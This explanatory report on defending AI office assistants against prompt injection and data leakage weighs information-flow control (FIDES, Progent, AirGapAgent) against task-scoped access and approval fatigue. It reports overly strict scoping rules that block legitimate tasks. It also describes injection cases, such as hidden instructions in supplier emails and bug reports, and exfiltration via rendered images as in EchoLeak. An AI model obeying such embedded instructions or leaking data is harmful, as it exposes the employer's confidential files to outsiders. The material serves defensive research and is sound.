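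FIDES can also limit the form of the quarantined model's answer. If the manager wants the assistant to add any meeting the supplier has requested, the planning model first needs only a yes-or-no answer about whether there is a request. That answer carries one bit, which is too little for an attacker's instruction. The quarantined model then extracts the date and time into another variable, whose contents go to the calendar tool but not to the planning model. Costa and colleagues did not test this feature because few of their tasks needed it.

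The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. There were 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, and none against FIDES with the policy checks on.

That result depends partly on how Costa and colleagues set up and scored the test. They marked as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks used, which a company facing a new attack couldn't do. They also inspected and ruled out three attacks on FIDES that AgentDojo's own scoring had counted as successes. Across all the designs, they ruled out cases where the software had blocked the action, the policies allowed it, or the attack had altered some text without changing what the agent did. So the zero means that no attack broke the policies, and a company would still have to choose policies that cover what it cares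 about.

The table gives the share of tasks that each design completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking.

| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Adding checks to an ordinary agent halved the number of office tasks it completed, and FIDES recovered more than half of that loss. In many of the failed banking tasks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to block. The checks rarely interfered with the travel tasks, where FIDES did worse mainly because GPT-4o had trouble using variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

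Both models are now old, and a better planner should fail fewer tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies CaMeL to groups of agents, predicts the same for CaMeL as models get better at planning and writing code.

Costa and colleagues did not optimise FIDES for speed. Each question to the quarantined model adds delay and more text to process, but they don't report how much.

FIDES tracks direct flows of data, so someone who can see which tools the agent uses, and in what order, may still infer a little about the data. An attacker can also manipulate the quarantined model's answer. For example, the supplier could try to make it leave late deliveries out of a summary. The labels would correctly mark the summary as untrusted and keep it within its permitted audience, but the manager would still get a misleading briefing.

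If an assistant displays images or links, the checks also have to cover its answers to the user. By default, FIDES checks actions such as sending email but treats an answer shown to the user as harmless. In EchoLeak, the data left when the browser loaded an image in such an answer. Costa and colleagues note that developers can extend the checks to answers, and Microsoft later recommended treating links to unapproved sites as public channels.

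### Fewer interruptions

Kolluri and colleagues, also working largely at Microsoft, note that defences like CaMeL and FIDES have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They argue that the comparison with unprotected agents is unfair because the tests gave protected agents no human help, while unprotected agents effectively had unlimited approval to act. In practice, a company worried about injection would make an unprotected agent ask permission before each important step.

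They therefore counted how often an agent has to ask for approval. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES but also gives the planning model the labels and policies, so it can choose steps the policies allow. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks without approval. These counts assume that people approve every blocked action in a task that succeeds.

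Some of the saving can come from letting the user vouch for a whole message. If an email lists ten jobs, the manager can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the manager overlooks a hidden instruction in the email, that single decision will make the software treat the instruction as trusted too.

### From research to products

In May 2026, Microsoft began releasing FIDES to developers as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). In the announcement's example, an agent reads a public bug report containing a hidden instruction to publish a secret file. The model may obey and open the file, but the software then blocks the agent from posting a public comment because its context contains private data.

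If a developer forgets to label a data source, the released version of FIDES treats its content as trusted and public by default, so neither check restricts it. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to grant access only with explicit permission. Microsoft says it may adopt a stricter default and has asked developers for their views.

Microsoft has also worked with GitHub to add experimental support to the command-line version of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. GitHub's connector can now label material from public projects as untrusted and from private ones as trusted. This is a reasonable first approximation, though an employee can copy an outsider's text into a private project. A separate prototype adds labels to some of the connectors that let agents use Microsoft 365 mail and Teams.

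These are all tools for people who build agents. Microsoft has not announced information-flow control as a setting in Microsoft 365 Copilot, so a company that buys the assistant can't turn it on. The company can ask whether the vendor tracks where data comes from and who may see it, and which ways of sending data out the checks cover.

### What injection classifiers add

Most products still rely heavily on classifiers and on models trained to resist injected instructions. Willison distrusts products that promise to catch "95% of attacks", which is a failing score in web security. As with ARBITER, an attacker can send many differently worded messages, and only one has to get through.

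Real attackers can do better than that because they can learn from each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger attacks, adapted to the defence, bypassed protections against prompt injection. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that GPT-Red, OpenAI's system for automatically attacking its own models, also consistently got past the defences of the newer GPT-5.5.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with a standard attack, not one adapted to it. Still, rewording the attack wouldn't help against the policy check, which depends on the labels, not the wording. An attacker would have to find a missing label, a badly chosen policy or an unchecked route out of the system. Real systems have these weaknesses, but developers can look for them and fix them, whereas nobody can list every possible wording of an instruction.

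Classifiers are still useful. They can run without changing how the assistant works, and they may catch the manipulated summary that information-flow control allows. They can also use the records that information-flow control keeps. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a checker that receives both the outgoing message and everything the agent may have drawn on, which helps it detect a paraphrased secret.

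Letting a classifier relax the labels is riskier. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might change a document's label from untrusted to trusted once a classifier has cleared it, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantees. If the classifier missed the instruction in the supplier's email, the policy check would treat the supplier's words as the manager's own.

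## How far can access be narrowed before the assistant stops being useful?

A company that buys Copilot can't add information-flow control to it, but can reduce what it reads. Copilot can't leak a document it can't read, whether by mistake or because of a hidden instruction, but it also can't use that document to help the purchasing manager.

### Four policies

A company can let the assistant use the employee's full permissions, limit it to a fixed subset of sites, restrict its access to the task in each request, or delay deployment until someone has corrected the permissions.

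| Policy | Who decides | What the employee notices | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full permissions | Everyone who has ever shared a file or added a person to a group | Nothing is off limits | Anything the employee can open can reach an answer or an attacker |
| Fixed subset of sites | Administrators, ideally with site owners | Good answers on some subjects and none on others | The list fits few projects exactly and goes out of date |
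| Task scope | The employee, a written rule or a model | Questions about access, and some incomplete answers | The scope omits something necessary or includes something dangerous |
| No deployment until repair | Executives and security managers | No assistant | Employees turn to other tools, and the repair never quite ends |

A fixed subset is easy to explain and test because it rarely changes. But if it includes the purchasing site and leaves out the legal department's, the manager's briefing will contain the contract price but omit a dispute about the contract. The assistant can also read the whole subset for every request, so a question about the canteen menu can bring up anything on the purchasing site.

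An assistant can stay useful with narrow access if that access changes with each task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this approach for autonomous agents. An agent would have only the access its current task needs, and would need explicit authorisation for more, instead of keeping broad permissions granted at deployment.

### What a smaller scope saves

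Suppose the purchasing manager can open 40,000 documents, 400 of them sensitive, and the supplier project covers 600 documents, 6 of them sensitive. (These figures are invented.) Limiting the assistant to the project's documents reduces the number of sensitive documents it can read from 400 to 6, or about 67-fold.

The total number of documents falls by the same factor, so the example assumes that the project's files are no more sensitive than the rest. If the project were a takeover and 60 of its 600 files were sensitive, the reduction would be less than sevenfold.

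The expected annual loss is p × V, where p is the chance of a leak in a given year and V is the value of the material the assistant can read. If p is 2% and each sensitive document is worth £10,000, the expected loss is £80,000 a year with full permissions, which cover 400 sensitive documents, and £1,200 with the project scope, which covers six. But documents are rarely equal in value. If one project file accounts for half the total value, the assistant can still read just over half of that value under the narrow scope.

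A narrow scope also gives the least protection against outsiders who are closest to the work. If a supplier sends an email with a hidden instruction, the assistant is most likely to retrieve it while working on that supplier's project, when its scope includes the information the supplier wants. The narrow scope keeps payroll files out of reach, but the instruction could still expose a memo about replacing the supplier.

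Nobody has measured p well. Companies seldom publish leaks, the known attacks on Copilot have no known victims, and the benchmarks use scenarios designed to provoke bad behavior. V is hard to measure too, because most sensitive files have no label and a document's value depends on who obtains it. The memo is worth a great deal to the supplier and almost nothing to a stranger. V also overstates the loss when a leak reveals one sentence instead of everything the assistant can read. The formula is therefore better for comparing policies than for setting a budget, since p cancels out if it is the same under both policies.

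Limiting the assistant to 600 documents also means it will miss any necessary document outside that set. Suppose a briefing needs four documents, and each independently has a 95% chance of being in scope. The assistant will have all four only about 81% of the time, so nearly one briefing in five will lack at least one document it needs.

### Letting the employee choose

The employee knows what the request is for, so they are an obvious person to set its scope. In Copilot, the manager should be able to approximate a task scope by turning off access to work data and attaching the contract and the supplier's email. But the manager can attach only what they remember, so the assistant would miss the forgotten chat about late deliveries, which is the kind of thing people use a search tool to find.

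People also tend to grant too much. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 205 people imagined training a personal assistant and decided what data it could share for tasks such as booking travel. At least once, 97% of them shared data that the task didn't need, and 91% withheld data that it did. Participants shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought it was necessary, and about 38% of the time even when they correctly considered it unnecessary. The scenarios were imaginary and involved personal data, so employees may treat company files differently.

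An assistant can instead ask for approval as it works, but people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of requests for individual actions. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

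The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most approvals with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison agrees that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that the check still missed 11%. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives a plausible reason for the fatigue. Users can't practically verify a stream of low-level actions, so they turn on automatic approval.

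The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They probably reject some for quality rather than safety, but the rate suggests that people pay more attention to one substantial question than to many small ones. An assistant that asks "May I search the supplier project and this month's mail?" may therefore get a more considered answer than one that asks about each file.

Software can also predict the employee's choices, which would reduce interruptions. Wu and colleagues built a model that predicted participants' decisions with 85.1% accuracy, or 66.9% without any record of a person's earlier decisions. But the model predicts what a person would allow, not what the task needs, so even a perfect version would repeat the person's oversharing.

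### Writing the scope down in advance

A written policy doesn't depend on anyone paying attention, and an attacker's email can't change it. Its weakness is that one rule has to cover many different tasks.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested task-based permission scoping on 600 requests from six departments of an invented company. Labels showed which of 15 permissions, such as reading email or querying a database, each request needed. Noyan gave the riskiest permissions a weight of 3 and the others 2 or 1, so an agent with all 15 had a total exposure of 31.

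That exposure fell by only 27.9% when each agent was limited to the permissions its department might ever need. A department's varied work requires many permissions, but any one task uses only a few of them.

Noyan also tried rules against dangerous combinations of permissions. One rule removed web access from any agent that could read uploaded files, because an agent with both permissions could send a confidential file outside the company. Noyan applied the rules to each department's full list of permissions before a task began. Since every department was allowed to read uploaded files, this rule removed web access from all of them. It blocked 31% of the legitimate tasks in Data and Analytics, although none of the blocked tasks needed an uploaded file. Noyan suggests blocking the second permission only when an agent that has used the first tries to use it. That should avoid nearly all the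 unnecessary refusals, but Noyan hasn't tested it.

### Letting a model propose the scope

A model can read each request and predict what access the request needs. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. Together with the department limits, the model removed 84.4% of the weighted exposure. It removed 78% of the exposure that remained under department limits alone, which are a more realistic starting point than giving every agent access to everything.

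However, 23% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Those losses count as successes in the exposure figure, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks short of a permission they needed and have a precision (the share of granted permissions that are necessary) of at least 90%. No version met both conditions.

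Without the department limits, Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, granted too few permissions in 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for the small model. But it granted unnecessary permissions in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model. A company can trade one error for the other by adjusting how confident the model must be before it grants a permission, but it can't eliminate both that way.

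These results are also of little help in deciding which documents an assistant should read, because Noyan's permissions cover whole tools. Permission to read email, for example, opens the entire mailbox. The purchasing manager's request needs both email and files, so a system like this would let the assistant read most of R(u). Noyan attributes much of the remaining error to such broad permissions and proposes dividing database access by the sensitivity of the data.

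The access an assistant needs also depends on how it does the work. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that can prepare a report on the company's own systems or send the records to an outside service. Both plans produce the report, but only the second needs permission to disclose the records. The manager's assistant could check for late deliveries by reading the delivery log or months of chat. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), agents often choose a tool with more privileges than they need. A scope that fits such a plan will be wider than the task requires.

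### Setting the scope before or after reading outside text

Noyan's model will grant too much access if an attacker can influence the task description. The obvious protection is to set the scope of access before the assistant reads anything from outside.

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), an early Google design, limits what a personal assistant can reveal to third parties such as restaurants and employers. One model receives the user's task and all the user's data, and selects the subset that the task needs. A second model talks to the third party and can see only that subset. The third party's messages never reach the first model, so a manipulative message can extract at most the selected subset. If an honest third party needs more, the assistant has to ask the user.

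In a test with Gemini Ultra, an ordinary agent under attack withheld 45% of the data it should have, while AirGapAgent withheld 97%. With no attack, the ordinary agent supplied 98.9% of the appropriate data and AirGapAgent 88.7%, so the protection blocked about one useful fact in ten. The data consisted of short facts about invented people, such as an allergy or a telephone number, which are much easier to sort than office documents. Gemini Ultra had also labelled which facts were appropriate to share, which probably improved its results.

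AirGapAgent depends on a clear request. When Bagdasarian and colleagues described only the general area of a task, such as "health" or "recommendations", average protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even without manipulation. For film recommendations, it fell from about 96% to 50%. A request like "Help me with the supplier" would cause the same problem, because the model can't tell whether the manager wants to renew the contract or end it.

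Some tasks also can't be fully scoped at the start. In an example from *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The list requires the agent to summarise recent mail and post the summary on Slack, but nobody can know that until the agent opens the email. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a design for programming agents, sets a limit for the whole task before the agent sees any project text or tool output. This is safer, but the limit would have to allow for such steps in advance, or the agent would fail at them.

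Progent lets the scope change. A model writes an initial policy from the user's request, listing the tools the agent may use and the values it may give them. In the example, the policy at first permits only a search for Alice's email. As the agent gathers more information, the model proposes updates, and software for checking logical statements compares the old and new policies. An update takes effect automatically only if it permits no action that the old policy did not already allow. Any other update needs approval. Adding permission to read mail and post to Slack would need approval, while restricting the Slack post to the user's own account would not. If another message contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox, the model may propose allowing it, but that update would need approval because it expands the policy.

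Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another set of simulated attacks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent lost little of its usefulness in either test. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the updates needed approval, few enough that a user might read them.

In these tests, though, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The low attack rates therefore came mostly from the model's judgement about what to propose, not from the formal guarantee. Successful attacks fell to zero when a person reviewed the policies, but that person was looking for inappropriate rules, which an employee in a hurry might not do.

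Progent is also stronger evidence for limiting actions than for limiting reading. Shi and colleagues let the agent use all non-sensitive read-only tools in every AgentDojo task. Progent doesn't cover attacks that change only the text of an answer, so it wouldn't stop a briefing from including a fact its readers shouldn't see.

### The case for broad access

An assistant that lacks a document can give a wrong answer that looks complete. For example, if it can't read a memo about replacing a supplier, it may write a briefing that recommends renewing the supplier's contract for three years. The manager who reads the briefing has permission to open the memo, but may not remember it and has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. The most valuable result of a search is often a document that the employee didn't know to ask for, and every method of narrowing access makes finding one less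 likely.

In tests, restricting access lost roughly a tenth of the useful facts with AirGapAgent and a fifth of the tasks with Noyan's system. Neither test compares employees doing the same real work with broad and narrow access, so they don't show how much broad access adds to productivity. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should judge least privilege by wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as by the attacks it prevents, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria.

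Anthropic reports that business customers who use its automatic check complete about 25% more code changes than those who don't. This comparison concerns fewer interruptions, not wider access, and customers who adopted the check may already have been more productive.

Broader access doesn't always improve answers. In the CI-Work tests, GPT-5 used a smaller share of the essential material as the number of items grew, and across models, messages that included more of the essential material also tended to leak more. Wider access makes the right document more likely to be available, but it also adds documents that compete with it.

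The other argument for broader access is that employees may abandon an assistant that rarely has what they need. If the manager pastes the memo into a private chatbot account, the company's labels, logs and exclusion rules no longer cover it, so a very strict policy could expose more information than a moderate one.

The closest evidence comes from programming, where people bypass checks within an approved tool. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. Gusto, one of its customers, adopted an automatic check because constant permission requests were pushing engineers to bypass permissions entirely. Office workers who can't find a document may behave the same way, but this evidence doesn't show how many would switch to an unapproved product.

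A product could reduce both problems by showing the employee what the scope leaves out. After a search of the 600 project files, ordinary software could check the rest of R(u) and report that three more documents match, without passing their text to the model. The manager is allowed to open all three, so the notice reveals nothing improper, and the manager could decide whether to add them.

### Waiting until permissions are repaired

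A survey that the software company CoreView published in July 2026 found that two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data. Palmer reports that three-quarters of top executives had ordered a delay, compared with 60% of managers. CoreView's chief executive, Simon Azzopardi, attributes the difference to senior leaders seeing how much old, uncorrected sharing Copilot would reveal. The difference could also reflect who has the authority to stop a deployment.

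The sample appears to have been 279 IT and security leaders, the number given for CoreView's *2026 State of Microsoft 365 Security Report*. Most respondents were in North America, according to SecurityBrief US. CoreView sells software for managing and securing Microsoft 365, so it benefits when companies believe they must clean up before using Copilot.

The headline figure counts a company that waited a month the same as one that abandoned the product. This may be why it is consistent with Syskit's finding that 76% of organisations had already deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data. Sources also report the reasons differently. Palmer writes that 73% of the organisations that delayed or cancelled did so for fear that AI could bring up confidential information, while CoreView gives 73% as the share of respondents who worry that AI is already doing so.

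CoreView also found that 48% of the organisations delaying Copilot were highly concerned about SharePoint links that work without signing in, compared with 14% of those that had deployed it. The companies with the worst permissions may be the ones waiting, or those that deployed Copilot may have stopped worrying afterwards. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Waiting to deploy makes most sense if it has an end date and a defined list of repairs, because a company that waits for perfect permissions will never deploy.
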